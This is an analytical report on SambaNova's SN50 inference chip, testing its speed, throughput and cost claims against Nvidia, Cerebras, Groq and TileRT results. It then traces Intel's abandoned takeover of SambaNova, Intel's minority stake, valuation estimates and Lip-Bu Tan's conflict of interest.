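| 5 times the speed | 895 tokens per second for one user on the SN50, 184 on Nvidia's B200 | Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit numbers, 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out |
| 1 to 25 times the throughput per chip | SN50 and B200 at the same interactivity | Same model and lengths, from 33 to 184 tokens per second per user |
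| A third of the cost | Average throughput per chip | Llama 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B and DeepSeek 671B, "assuming a latency budget" |

The exact speed ratio is 4.9. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1.1 seconds on the SN50 and 5.4 on the B200.

SambaNova's headline claim about "competitive chips" is based only on the B200. The announcement does not compare the SN50 with chips from Cerebras or Groq, which also specialize in fast decode. The choice of 8-bit numbers also affects the comparison, because the B200 can run models with 4-bit numbers, which halves the data it has to read. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the fastest result for the open-weight model GLM-5 with conventional GPU software was 136 tokens per second per user with 8-bit numbers and 256 with 4-bit numbers. The SN50 can store 4-bit numbers and would gain from them too, but SambaNova published no 4-bit comparison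 for Llama.

The threefold cost advantage is actually an average throughput advantage. SambaNova did not state the latency budget it assumed, meaning the longest users may have to wait. Without it, the average is hard to interpret, because on Llama alone the advantage ranges from nothing to 25-fold depending on the speed.

SambaNova's *Introducing the SN50 RDU*, a post on the company's developer forum, also claims "8x the savings" over B200s on models like gpt-oss. This is hard to reconcile with the threefold average. If that is an ordinary average across three models, their advantages add up to 9, so an eightfold advantage on gpt-oss would leave only 1 for Llama and DeepSeek combined. SambaNova probably calculated the eightfold figure at a higher speed, where GPUs do worse, or included savings unrelated to throughput.

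### Why the advantage grows from 1 to 25

InferenceX results usually appear as a curve, with interactivity on the horizontal axis and throughput per chip on the vertical axis. Each point is one way of running the model, and the curve joins the best ones. It slopes downwards because increasing interactivity reduces throughput per chip.

On such a chart, the vertical distance between the curves at a given interactivity shows how much more one chip produces while giving its users the same speed. The right-hand end of each curve shows the highest speed that chip can give one user. SambaNova bases its 1-fold to 25-fold claim on the curves' heights and its fivefold claim on their right-hand ends.

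The imaginary chip from the first section shows why the two can differ so much. It needs 10 milliseconds per step to read the model's weights and another 0.2 milliseconds for each user's KV cache. Suppose a faster chip reads the weights in 2 milliseconds and is otherwise identical. The table shows how many users each can serve at a given speed:

| Tokens per second for each user | Users on the ordinary chip | Users on the faster chip | Throughput advantage |
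|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times |
| 50 | 50 | 90 | 1.8 times |
| 83 | 10 | 50 | 5 times |
| 98 | 1 | 41 | 41 times |

For a single user, the faster chip is only 4.6 times as fast. But at 98 tokens per second, the ordinary chip can serve just one user, while the faster chip has plenty of time left in each step to serve others. The advantage grows mainly because the ordinary chip's throughput falls sharply. The faster chip's throughput also falls from row to row, but only slightly. Above 98 tokens per second, the ordinary chip cannot provide the service at all, so the ratio has no meaning.

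An average over such a curve depends heavily on where the range ends. The average advantage in the table is 12 with all four rows and 2.7 without the last one, so SambaNova's average of 3 could have been much higher or lower with a different latency budget.

The 25-fold advantage on Llama applies at the B200's top speed, 184 tokens per second. If the B200 result was for one user on a server with eight GPUs, each GPU produced 23 output tokens per second. Twenty-five times that is 575 per SN50, so a rack of 16 chips would serve 50 users at 184 tokens per second each. Reading the weights and caches for them would take about 59% of the rack's memory bandwidth. That is possible, but it is almost twice the share the rack achieved with a single user on MiniMax M2.7.

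At the other end, 33 tokens per second is close to what many customers were getting at the time. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 in February 2026 delivered about 35 tokens per second. By SambaNova's own figures, an SN50 has no throughput advantage over a B200 on Llama at that speed, so a company that runs ordinary chatbots would benefit only if the SN50 were cheaper.

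### Projections and an unclear baseline

In SambaNova's speed comparison between the SN50 and a GPU, SemiAnalysis had measured only the GPU. SambaNova labelled both sets of figures "SemiAnalysis InferenceX", so Tom's Hardware presented both as results from that benchmark. The Next Platform describes the SN50 curves for Llama and gpt-oss as SambaNova's own model of how the chip would perform. The chip was still months from shipping.

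SambaNova did not say how many SN50s the figure of 895 tokens per second is based on. This is a serious omission because a single rack's memory bandwidth is too low for that speed without speculative decoding. The Next Platform noted that the size of the system was unclear and called the shape of the Llama curve "kinda funny". For gpt-oss, it reported that the SN50 and the B200 perform equally well up to a certain speed, after which their performance diverges. That change could mark the point where SambaNova's model switches to a different number of chips, but the company did not explain it.

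It is also unclear which Nvidia system was used in the comparison. SambaNova names the B200, which Nvidia sells in servers with eight GPUs. According to The Next Platform, the official InferenceX machine was a GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs. InferenceX lists the two as separate products, so SambaNova probably used the smaller server.

The choice of Nvidia system matters little for the speed claim, since a single user benefits little from having 72 GPUs. Patel and colleagues found that the large rack had almost no advantage on DeepSeek-R1 at 130 tokens per second per user. The choice could matter much more for the throughput claim. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the large rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in the smaller server. If the SN50 has a threefold advantage over the B200 at that speed, it would have almost none over a GPU in the large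 rack.

Better software also raises GPU results. On the B200, throughput with SGLang doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. In one of Patel and colleagues' comparisons, multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens, cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. A buyer in December 2026 should therefore compare the SN50 with current GPU results instead of relying on the February ratios.

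### From throughput to cost per token

The cost of a token depends on what a chip costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar* gives hourly costs for a large cloud company that owns its chips. They include the purchase price, spread over the chip's working life, as well as the running costs:

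| Chip | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $1.22 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 |
| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 |

According to SemiAnalysis, a B200 running MiniMax M2.7 handles 10,432 tokens per second when each user receives 37 tokens per second. That is 37.6 million tokens per hour, at a cost of 4.6 cents per million. When each user receives 62 tokens per second, the B200 handles 5,345 per second, and the cost rises to 9 cents per million. These figures count both input and output tokens, with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. If the whole cost is assigned to output tokens, a million of them cost 41 cents at the lower speed and 81 cents at the higher one.

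Higher throughput lowers the cost per token only if the hourly cost rises by a smaller percentage. For example, at 62 tokens per second per user, the GB300 costs 8.8 cents per million tokens, almost the same as the B200. Since the GB300 costs 34% more per hour, this implies that it handles about 36% more tokens per hour.

The same applies to the SN50. Suppose it really has three times the B200's throughput at this speed, or about 16,000 tokens per second. Its cost per token then depends on an hourly cost that SambaNova has not published:

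| Assumed cost per SN50-hour | Cost per million tokens | Compared with the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.87 | 1.5 cents | 6 times cheaper |
| $1.73 | 3 cents | 3 times cheaper |
| $3.46 | 6 cents | 1.5 times cheaper |
| $5.19 | 9 cents | Same cost |

SambaNova's claim is correct only in the second row, where an SN50 costs the same per hour as a B200. The true saving could be larger or smaller. The SN50's older memory should make it cheaper to produce than a B200, but each chip contains two very large pieces of silicon and comes with a lot of DDR5. Customers also pay SambaNova's price, not its production cost. The Next Platform found no public price in February, and there was still none for the Supermicro racks in November, according to Nexithon Technologies.

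Lower power consumption saves too little money to settle the question either. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an SN50 and its share of the rack use about 10 cents of electricity per hour, compared with about 14 cents for a Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The 4-cent difference is small compared with an hourly cost of nearly $2, so the price of the chip matters far more.

A comparison based on decode alone also leaves out the GPUs that handle prefill. For systems that separate the two phases, SemiAnalysis divides costs by the number of decode chips or prefill chips instead of the total, and warns against comparing the results directly with those of systems that don't. In SambaNova's July demonstration, four H200s at $1.22 per hour supported 16 SN50s. If an SN50-hour cost $1.73, the GPUs would add 18% to the rack's hourly cost.

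### The tests of July 2026

In July, two outside testers measured the SN50 running MiniMax M2.7:

| Tester | SN50 setup | Prompt | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 16 chips | 10,000 tokens | 763 |
| Artificial Analysis | 16 chips | Short | Up to 850 |
| Artificial Analysis | 16 chips | Long | Over 450 |
| SemiAnalysis | 16 chips on one stream | Not stated | About 800 |
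| SemiAnalysis | Two groups of eight chips | Not stated | About 400 |

The 763 figure comes from the system with four H200s for prefill. Mann (2026), in *Intel-backed AI chip startup SambaNova breathes new life into aging Nvidia GPUs*, a report for The Register, describes it as several times faster than competing providers achieved with GPUs alone. The results for short and long prompts come from SambaNova's account of the same demonstration. SambaNova also published SemiAnalysis's results, on 30 July. Its later sales page, *Turn your neocloud into a premium inference cloud*, gives about 820 tokens per second for the faster setup.

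The two testers' results agree well enough to make the speed credible, and it is far above the usual range for GPUs. SemiAnalysis's comparison of the B200 with AMD's MI355X on this model covers speeds of 14 to 110 tokens per second per user. The B200 can probably go somewhat faster, since the range includes only speeds that both chips reach. Even so, SambaNova's fivefold advantage looks realistic for MiniMax M2.7, and the SN50 achieved it with only one rack.

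The throughput results are less impressive than they sound. SambaNova writes that at 400 tokens per second per user, the SN50's throughput was "starting to approach the fastest throughput of B200s". SambaNova presumably meant the B200's throughput at its fastest settings, where GPUs serve few users, because the claim cannot be true of the B200's highest throughput. Each group of eight SN50s can read 14.7 terabytes per second, or 37 gigabytes for each step at that speed. Different users' tokens mostly need different experts, so five users require about that much data. Without speculative decoding, the whole rack could therefore serve at most ten users, or 250 output tokens per second per chip. A B200 produces about 1,160 output tokens per second when each user receives 37 tokens per second.

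The SN50 would probably fall behind at moderate speeds too. At 62 tokens per second per user, a rack can read at most 474 gigabytes per step. The model's weights take up 229 of those, which leaves enough for the KV caches of about 113 users at 2.2 gigabytes each. Even if it used its memory perfectly, each SN50 would produce about 440 output tokens per second. SemiAnalysis's figure for the B200 at this speed corresponds to about 590. Storing the caches as 8-bit numbers would double the SN50's limit, but no real system gets close to perfect memory use. For this model, the SN50's cost advantage at ordinary speeds would have to come from a lower price.

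SambaNova has published only two points of the SN50's curve, and it gave no throughput number for either. A complete curve would show the speed at which the SN50 overtakes the B200, which is what a buyer most needs to know. The official InferenceX results still did not include the SN50 in August 2026, when SemiAnalysis's cost list contained only Nvidia and AMD chips. SambaNova wrote in its account of the July test that it looked forward to taking part in InferenceX. It was still advertising the July test on its home page in September.

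An official entry would also need to reflect how agents work. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that InferenceX uses random text and turns off the reuse of cached prompts, so real services can be cheaper than the benchmark suggests. SemiAnalysis has since developed AgentX, which replays recorded sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Its median input is 140,000 tokens, and servers could in theory take 99.2% of a typical input from the cache. The SN50's decode speed falls by almost half with long prompts, so this test would be harder for it in that respect. But the test would also let SambaNova show whether the chip's large DDR5 memory helps keep caches available.

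### What very fast tokens cost

If the rack served a single user at 800 tokens per second, it would produce 2.88 million tokens per hour. At an assumed $1.73 per SN50-hour, and with four H200s for prefill, a million output tokens would cost $11.31. The rack would be 13 times as fast as a B200 running at 62 tokens per second, but each output token would cost 14 times as much.

This is a good tradeoff by GPU standards, since a tenfold increase in speed reduced throughput thirtyfold in the GPU example from the first section. But it still means that SambaNova's customers have to charge much more for fast tokens than for ordinary ones.

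Some users do pay more for speed. In February, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model that is about 2.5 times as fast and costs 6 to 12 times as much, according to Patel and colleagues. SambaNova cites a smaller premium, noting that MiniMax charges more than twice as much for high-speed output. On the same page, it promises a return on investment in six months to neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power.

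SambaNova gives no calculation to support its promise that a rack can pay for itself in six months, but the July setup allows a rough check. At 400 tokens per second for each user, a rack can produce at most 4,000 output tokens per second across all users. Running day and night for six months, it would produce 63 billion tokens, which would bring in $315,000 at $5 per million. The rack, its electricity, the prefill GPUs and the building would together have to cost less than that. Charges for input tokens would add revenue, but demand varies during the day, and the rack would not reach its theoretical maximum. The promise could come true with a low purchase price or very high token prices, but a buyer can't rely on it without either figure.

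### Competition for fast decode

SambaNova compared the SN50 with GPUs that run a model as a long series of kernels. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis published results for TileRT, a program that instead compiles all of decode into one kernel on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. The kernel keeps running from token to token, with some groups of threads fetching data while others calculate or communicate. SambaNova's dataflow uses much the same idea on a chip with a different design.

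On a server with eight B200s, TileRT ran GLM-5 at 494 tokens per second for one user, using 8-bit numbers, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. This was 3.6 times the best conventional result at the same precision. With 8,000 input tokens, the speed fell to 340 tokens per second.

The SN50s were much faster, at 800 tokens per second, but they had to read only about 11 gigabytes of weights per token for MiniMax M2.7, while the GPUs had to read about 42 for GLM-5. If neither test used speculative decoding, the eight GPUs were reading 20.7 terabytes of useful data per second and the 16 SN50s 8.8, or about 30% of each system's memory bandwidth. This suggests that with the right software, GPUs can use their bandwidth about as well as the SN50 does, although a large model like GLM-5 makes that easier.

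Similar software could also shrink the fivefold advantage on Llama. At 184 tokens per second, an eight-GPU B200 server uses 20% of its bandwidth. If it used half, one user would receive about 460 tokens per second, and the SN50's projected 895 would be about twice as fast.

TileRT has serious limits, however. When SemiAnalysis tested it, each server could handle only one request at a time. At $1.73 per GPU-hour, a million output tokens from a constantly busy server would cost $7.78, excluding prefill. Serving a single user on a SambaRack SN50 would cost $9.61 per million at the same hourly cost per chip, also excluding prefill, but SambaNova can divide the rack and serve several users at 400 tokens per second. TileRT also supports very few models, including GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A new kind of attention can make much of its carefully planned kernel useless, a problem familiar to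 SambaNova's engineers.

TileRT's biggest advantage is that GPU owners don't have to buy anything. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai already use it for high-speed versions of their models. SemiAnalysis argues that many buyers will prefer this approach because they can return the GPUs to other work when demand for fast tokens falls. TileRT therefore makes SambaNova's offer less attractive to GPU owners, who were the main audience for the July demonstration. But an operator whose GPUs are busy would still have to buy more hardware to offer fast decode, and could choose the SN50.

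Other specialized chips are faster than the SN50. The table shows the highest speeds reported for one user:

| System | Model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 SN50s | MiniMax M2.7 | About 800 | Measured by SemiAnalysis |
| SN50, number of chips unknown | Llama 3.3 70B | 895 | Projected by SambaNova |
| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5 | 494 | Measured by SemiAnalysis |
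| Cerebras CS-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,100 to 2,500 | Reported by Hart |
| Groq's cloud with LPX | Gemma 4 31B | Up to 3,431 | Reported by Hart |

The Cerebras figure is the easiest to compare because it is for the same model SambaNova used at the launch. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) puts the CS-4 at 2.3 to 2.8 times the speed SambaNova projected for the SN50. Cerebras claims up to 30 times the speed of GPU systems on its product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*. Like SambaNova's fivefold claim, this is a manufacturer's best case. But if Hart's figure is right, SambaNova can no longer call the SN50 the fastest chip for agents, as it did in February.

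Groq's result is for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with less than half as many weights as Llama 3.3. If speed depended only on the number of weights, Groq's result would be equivalent to about 1,500 tokens per second on Llama, still well above 895. Nvidia's Groq system, the Groq 3 LPX, has been in full production since August, according to *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026).

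Cerebras and Groq owe their speed to SRAM. The wafer-sized chip in the CS-3, the CS-4's predecessor, can read 21,000 terabytes per second from its SRAM, as much as about 11,000 SN50s can read from their HBM. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so the weights of MiniMax M2.7 would need at least six wafers, while they would fit in the HBM of four SN50s. The SN50's best chance is therefore with large models at several hundred tokens per second, where conventional GPU software has difficulty reaching such speeds and SRAM-based systems need a lot of silicon. SambaNova calls this the "Goldilocks Zone". The SN50's ability to attract customers there will depend heavily on its price, since Cerebras and Groq can offer higher speeds and GPUs with TileRT can already reach the lower part of that range.

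## From takeover talks to a minority stake

Intel explored buying all of SambaNova during the second half of 2025. The talks failed, and in February 2026 Intel instead bought shares that raised its stake to 8.2%. Lip-Bu Tan, who runs Intel and chairs SambaNova, had interests on both sides throughout. After the February deal, investment funds linked to him still owned more of SambaNova than Intel did.

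### A startup running out of cash

In 2021, SambaNova raised $676 million at a valuation of about $5 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, led the round. Intel and Walden International, the venture capital firm Tan founded, also took part, according to ABI Research.

SambaNova's revenue was too low to support that valuation. Reuters' *Intel pursued deals that boosted CEO Lip-Bu Tan's fortune, sources say* (2025) reports that demand was higher for Nvidia's chips, which suit a wider range of AI work, and that SambaNova was close to running out of cash. Tan, who already chaired the board, became executive chairman in 2024 to help the company grow faster. In April 2025, SambaNova laid off 77 people in California. It also looked for new investors but found few. It could either raise money at a much lower valuation or look for a buyer. Bankers thought the company was worth $2 billion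 to about $3 billion at most.

Tan became Intel's chief executive in March 2025, and that summer he asked Intel to look at a deal with SambaNova. People inside Intel debated the argument for buying SambaNova, which was that it would bring technology and engineers for building AI chips.

In October, Intel Capital invested $10 million in SambaNova through a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), according to Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Funds linked to Tan invested another $10 million in the same way. With a SAFE, the company gets the cash immediately and the investor receives shares later, usually at a price based on the next funding round. This lets a company raise money before anyone has agreed on what it is worth.

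Intel was therefore helping to keep SambaNova in business while considering whether to buy it. This made sense if Intel wanted SambaNova's engineers, since a chip company that can't pay its engineers soon loses them. But the money also slightly reduced the pressure on SambaNova to sell.

### What the term sheet committed each side to

The talks became public on 30 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Intel Is Said to Be in Talks to Buy Chip Startup SambaNova* (2025) reported that they were preliminary and that the price would likely be below SambaNova's 2021 valuation of $5 billion. By 10 December the companies had signed a non-binding term sheet, according to Reuters. On 12 December, Bloomberg Law's *Intel Is Said to Near $1.6 Billion Deal for Chip Firm SambaNova* (2025) put the price at about $1.6 billion including debt and reported that a deal could come as soon as January.

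A term sheet is a short summary of a planned deal's main points, such as price and conditions. The buyer then examines the seller's accounts, contracts and technology while lawyers draft a merger agreement. Only that agreement commits both sides to the sale, and shareholders and regulators may still have to approve it.

This term sheet was non-binding, so it could be withdrawn without penalty, as TechRadar's *Intel set to buy AI chip specialist* noted. Such documents often contain a few binding clauses, typically requiring confidentiality and barring the seller from negotiating with anyone else for some weeks. Intel and SambaNova have not published theirs. But SambaNova had also signed term sheets with potential financial investors, Bloomberg Law reported, and could still accept their investment instead of selling the company. Intel could also decide not to buy after reviewing SambaNova's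 accounts.

On 21 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* reported that SambaNova was now seeking $300 million to $500 million from technology companies, chipmakers and other investors. Intel was considering whether to invest more.

### A low price, and Nvidia's much higher one

Intel would have paid $1.6 billion, less than a third of SambaNova's 2021 valuation and a fifth less than the bankers' lowest estimate. The price included debt, so SambaNova's owners would have received $1.6 billion minus what the company owed. The amount of debt is not public.

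According to The Next Platform, SambaNova had raised $1.48 billion by February 2026, about $1.1 billion of it before that month's round. A sale would therefore have done little more than return investors' money. Venture investors usually have the right to be paid before ordinary shareholders, so employees with shares could have received very little.

In late December 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion deal with Groq, which gave SambaNova's owners a reason to hope for more. The deal was worth 12.5 times the $1.6 billion reported for SambaNova, and The Next Platform argues that the lower price was no longer enough after that. It also speculates that Nvidia may have paid so much partly to make SambaNova and Cerebras too expensive for anyone else.

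Groq's price is a poor guide to SambaNova's value, however. Nvidia took over most of Groq's technology and staff and left behind a company with a cloud service and no plans for future chips. The Next Platform calls this an "acquihire" and says Intel could have tried the same with SambaNova. The same chip design would also have been worth much more to Nvidia than to Intel, because Nvidia can sell it to the many customers who already buy its GPUs, while Intel has few customers for AI accelerators.

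### The shares Intel bought instead

In February, Intel Capital invested $35 million in SambaNova's funding round, and its $10 million SAFE turned into shares. It expected to add another $15 million once regulators had approved. Intel gives the resulting stakes:

| | Intel Capital | Funds linked to Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the February round | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| After Intel's $35 million | 8.2% | 9.8% |
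| After a further $15 million from Intel | 9.0% (expected) | 9.8% (expected) |

The Tan-linked funds invested $5 million in February in addition to their SAFE. Their share still fell because other investors put in much more.

These percentages reveal roughly what SambaNova was worth. Let V be its value in millions of dollars after Intel's last $15 million. Just before that payment, the company is worth V − 15, and Intel owns 8.2% of it. Afterwards, Intel owns 9.0% of the total:

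0.082 × (V − 15) + 15 = 0.09 × V.

This gives a V of about 1,720, or $1.7 billion. Dividing $15 million by the 0.8-point increase would give $1.9 billion, which is too high because the new shares also dilute Intel's existing ones. Because the stakes are rounded, 8.2% could be anything from 8.15% to 8.25%, and 9.0% anything from 8.95% to 9.05%, so the value could be anywhere from $1.5 billion to just under $2 billion. The estimate would be lower if other investors put in money at the same time, but they probably put in little, because the share held by Tan's funds barely changes in this step.

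The larger change earlier in the round leads to the same estimate. Intel invested $45 million and its share rose from 6.8% to 8.2%, while Tan's funds invested $15 million and their share still fell to 9.8%. Assuming the SAFEs converted to shares at the price new investors paid, both figures are consistent with investors putting in a total of about $310 million and SambaNova being worth about $1.7 billion afterwards.

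An investor gave the technology publication The Information a slightly higher figure, about $2 billion. *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, a Chinese-language article by 董, is based on that report. Either way, the investors who joined in February valued the company at around $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion before adding their own money, which is close to what Intel had reportedly been willing to pay for all of it.

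The further $15 million needed clearance under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires buyers to notify the US competition authorities of large share purchases and wait for a review. The test counts the value of all the shares the buyer would then own, so a small addition to a large stake can require a filing. *Intel’s Sambanova deal gets U.S. antitrust clearance* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the authorities finished their review by 1 May. PYMNTS explains that they decided not to act at this stage, which does not mean they endorsed Intel's strategy. The review concerns competition and does not address whether Intel's chief executive has a conflict of interest.

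Intel probably made the payment after that, though neither company seems to have announced it. In June, The Information reported that Intel's stake was about 9%, which would be consistent with Intel having paid, but that number could also come from Intel's own forecast in March.

### Why the takeover failed

Reuters could not determine why the acquisition did not happen (*Intel looks to put millions more into SambaNova startup*, 2026). The companies have not fully explained it either, so several accounts remain plausible.

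According to StorageNewsletter's *SambaNova and Intel Stopped Their Merger Talk*, SambaNova stepped back from the merger to raise money instead, after its business had improved over several months and it had won several major contracts. Fintool's *Intel Bets on Startup Its CEO Invested In* (2026), an AI-written news summary, quotes Liang, SambaNova's chief executive, as saying that staying independent was quickly and obviously "the best path for the company". SambaNova also told Reuters that 2025 had been its strongest year. A company that had just lost a buyer would probably make the same claims, but SambaNova did have a choice, since it had term sheets from other investors before the talks stalled and raised more than $350 million a month later.

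Intel also had good reasons to back out. It had bought two AI chip startups, Nervana for $400 million in 2016 and Habana for $2 billion in 2019. The Next Platform writes that neither purchase achieved anything practical. After the Habana deal, senior leaders left to form a rival effort, which hurt Intel's program, according to CTech. Buying SambaNova would have carried the same risk, because its compiler depends on engineers who know it well. Intel was also developing its own inference GPU, and some of its employees doubted the case for the deal.

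Tan's conflict of interest was another obstacle. Funds linked to him owned 10.9% of SambaNova before the February round. At a price of $1.6 billion, Intel, which Tan runs, would have paid them up to $174 million, before debts and any special rights of other investors. Intel's directors would have had to defend that payment to shareholders. Still, the publicity did not end the talks immediately, as they were at an advanced stage two days after Reuters described Tan's role in detail.

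The Groq deal probably influenced the decision less than one might expect from the gap between $20 billion and $1.6 billion. If it had greatly raised the price of inference startups, the February investors should have paid much more than Intel had offered, but they paid about the same. Their investment let SambaNova's owners keep most of their shares and wait for a better price, which would have been attractive even without Groq. Most likely, SambaNova found enough money to avoid a sale at a low price, and Intel didn't want the company badly enough to raise its offer.

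### After the July round

In July 2026, SambaNova raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $11 billion, including the new money, according to SambaNova (2026). The new shares made up an eleventh of the company, so the stake of any investor who did not take part shrank by an eleventh. Intel's stake would have fallen from 9.0% to 8.2%, or to 7.5% if the $15 million never arrived.

However, Verdict lists Intel Capital among the July investors, along with A&E Investment, one of the funds linked to Tan. Neither firm's investment amount is public. To stay at 9.0%, Intel would have had to invest $90 million, twice what it had invested in the previous October and February combined. Quartz (2026) reported that SambaNova expected to complete a second part of the round within weeks, which would have diluted existing stakes further. Intel's stake is therefore probably around 8% or 9%, but outsiders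 cannot calculate it exactly.

The increase in value matters more than the change in percentage. Before any new investment in July, Intel's 9.0% was worth about $900 million on paper. Intel had paid $60 million for the latest part of that stake, assuming the last payment went through, plus an undisclosed sum in earlier rounds. Tan's funds held 9.8%, worth about $980 million, while the takeover would have paid them at most $174 million.

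In hindsight, the failed takeover was a missed opportunity for Intel's shareholders and a very good outcome for Tan's funds. Intel could have bought the whole company for about a sixth of what investors thought it was worth seven months later, in the July round. The comparison is not quite fair, because SambaNova might have done less well inside Intel. It sells its chips to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs, and customers might have been warier of an Intel subsidiary. But Tan's two roles can conflict sharply, since Intel's chief executive should have wanted a low price in December, and as an investor he was much better off without a sale.

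### Tan's roles at both companies

Tan has chaired SambaNova since November 2017, according to Intel. Walden co-led its first large funding round, which raised $56 million in 2018. Tan was also on SoftBank's board until 2022, including when SoftBank led the $676 million round. SoftBank declined to tell Reuters whether he had helped persuade it to invest. He also joined Intel's board in 2022, left in August 2024, and returned to the company as chief executive seven months later.

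He still held the position at SambaNova in the summer of 2026. On 25 June, *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026) described him as SambaNova's executive chairman and cited him as the source for the size of its next funding round. There has been no sign since then that he has stepped down. Intel, where he is chief executive, invested in that round two weeks after the article appeared.

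Tan holds his financial interest through the investment firms and funds Walden, Celesta Capital, Factory and A&E Investments, which together own the 9.8%. Venture funds mostly invest other people's money and pay their managers part of the profits, so Tan's personal share is presumably much smaller than the funds' $980 million. Intel has not disclosed it. Reuters put his total wealth at well over $500 million in December 2025, but could not work out how much Intel's investments had added.

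Tan also chaired Rivos, another AI chip startup, and suggested in the summer of 2025 that Intel buy it. According to Reuters, Intel's board told him that he had a conflict of interest and lacked an AI strategy that would justify the purchase. Tan asked one of his executives to present a new AI plan, and Intel began talks with Rivos about a partnership. When Meta made an offer for Rivos, Intel made one too, and Meta raised its bid. Rivos had been seeking funding at a $2 billion valuation. Some of Reuters' sources put Meta's final package at around $4 billion.

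Intel never bought Rivos, but its bid helped raise the price that Meta paid to Rivos's shareholders, including Tan. An offer from Intel can therefore benefit him even if it fails. Intel's interest may have similarly helped SambaNova, because investors in February knew that Intel had recently been willing to pay about $1.6 billion for the company. There is no evidence that Tan planned either outcome.

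### Who decides when Tan steps aside

Since Tan's arrival, Intel has had rules that require him to recuse himself, meaning that he takes no part in a decision from which he might benefit. Reuters reports that he may not attend or vote when Intel's board or Intel Capital's investment committee decides on such a deal. Different people then handle different kinds of decisions:

| Decision | Who handles it without Tan | Relationship to Tan |
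|---|---|---|
| Investment by Intel Capital | David Zinsner, chief financial officer | Reports to Tan |
| February collaboration with SambaNova | Kevork Kechichian, head of the data-centre group | Works under Tan |
| Review of deals that may benefit an insider | Audit committee of the board | Independent directors |

The first arrangement is the weakest. Intel had planned to turn Intel Capital into a separate company, but Tan reversed the plan and had the unit report to him. Its investment committee has only two members, Tan and Zinsner. When Tan steps aside, Zinsner decides alone whether to put Intel's money into a company chaired by his boss, and he knows what Tan would prefer without being told. Two of Reuters' sources said that some Intel employees felt obliged to explore deals with Tan's companies to win his support.

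In *OK, no wedding, but can we still date?*, Peddie confirms that Tan took no part in the February negotiations. According to Fintool, Intel executive Kechichian oversaw them in his place. Kechichian had joined Intel in September 2025. That month, the analyst Holger Mueller told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Tan had hand-picked all the executives in Intel's new round of appointments.

Recusal also covers only individual decisions about SambaNova. As chief executive, Tan still decides how much Intel spends on its own GPUs and how soon they reach the market. Those GPUs could eventually compete with the SN50. Delaying one of them might help SambaNova without counting as a deal between the two companies.

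The audit committee is the strongest safeguard, because its members do not work for Tan. In January 2026 it had four members, all independent directors, and its chair was Stacy Smith, the executive chairman of the memory maker Kioxia. Intel's policy requires a review of any transaction over $120,000 in which an executive, a director, a large shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest. Intel's legal and finance staff look at it first. If the person's interest could be significant, the committee reviews the facts and can approve the deal, reject it or cancel it afterwards. It may consider whether the terms are as good as an unrelated company would get, how large the insider's interest is, and whether Intel could buy something comparable elsewhere.

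Intel probably paid a fair price for its February investment. It bought the same class of shares as Vista Equity Partners and Cambium Capital, the outside firms that led the round, and they had no reason to overpay for the benefit of Tan's funds. The committee had less evidence for judging the price of the October SAFE, when SambaNova was short of cash and relied on its existing investors to stay in business. Commercial agreements are even harder to judge, because no outside investor sets the price of a sales partnership.

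Even if the price was fair, Intel might have done better to invest the $45 million in another AI chip company, or in none.

The policy approves some smaller deals in advance, without committee review. A deal qualifies if the insider's only link to the other company is as a director or as the owner of less than 10%, and the amount is no more than $1 million or 2% of that company's yearly revenue, whichever is higher. Intel's investments in SambaNova were far too large. The $35 million would have qualified only if SambaNova had yearly revenue of at least $1.75 billion. If its revenue were $100 million, Intel could buy up to $2 million of its services without a review, provided that Tan's link to SambaNova fits the exception. It is doubtful that his link fits, because the exception for employees excludes executive officers, and an executive chairman may count as one.

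### What Intel told its shareholders

US rules require companies to disclose deals of more than $120,000 in which an insider has a material interest. Intel did so in March 2026, a year after Tan's appointment. Its proxy statement does not name SambaNova, which appears as "Company D", an AI infrastructure company. Reuters identified it and three other startups by comparing the details with public announcements:

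| Company | Intel Capital's investment since January 2025 | Intel's stake afterwards | Stake of Tan's funds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SambaNova | $45 million | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 3D Glass Solutions | $8 million | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| EPIC Microsystems | $3.4 million | 4.6% | 11.8% |
| OPAQUE Systems | $2.3 million | 13.7% | 15.2% |

SambaNova received more than three quarters of the $58.7 million. The audit committee reviewed and approved all of these investments, according to Intel. Intel already held shares in three of the four companies before Tan became chief executive. Reuters found that Intel Capital had invested alongside Tan or his firms at least 12 times between 2019 and his appointment.

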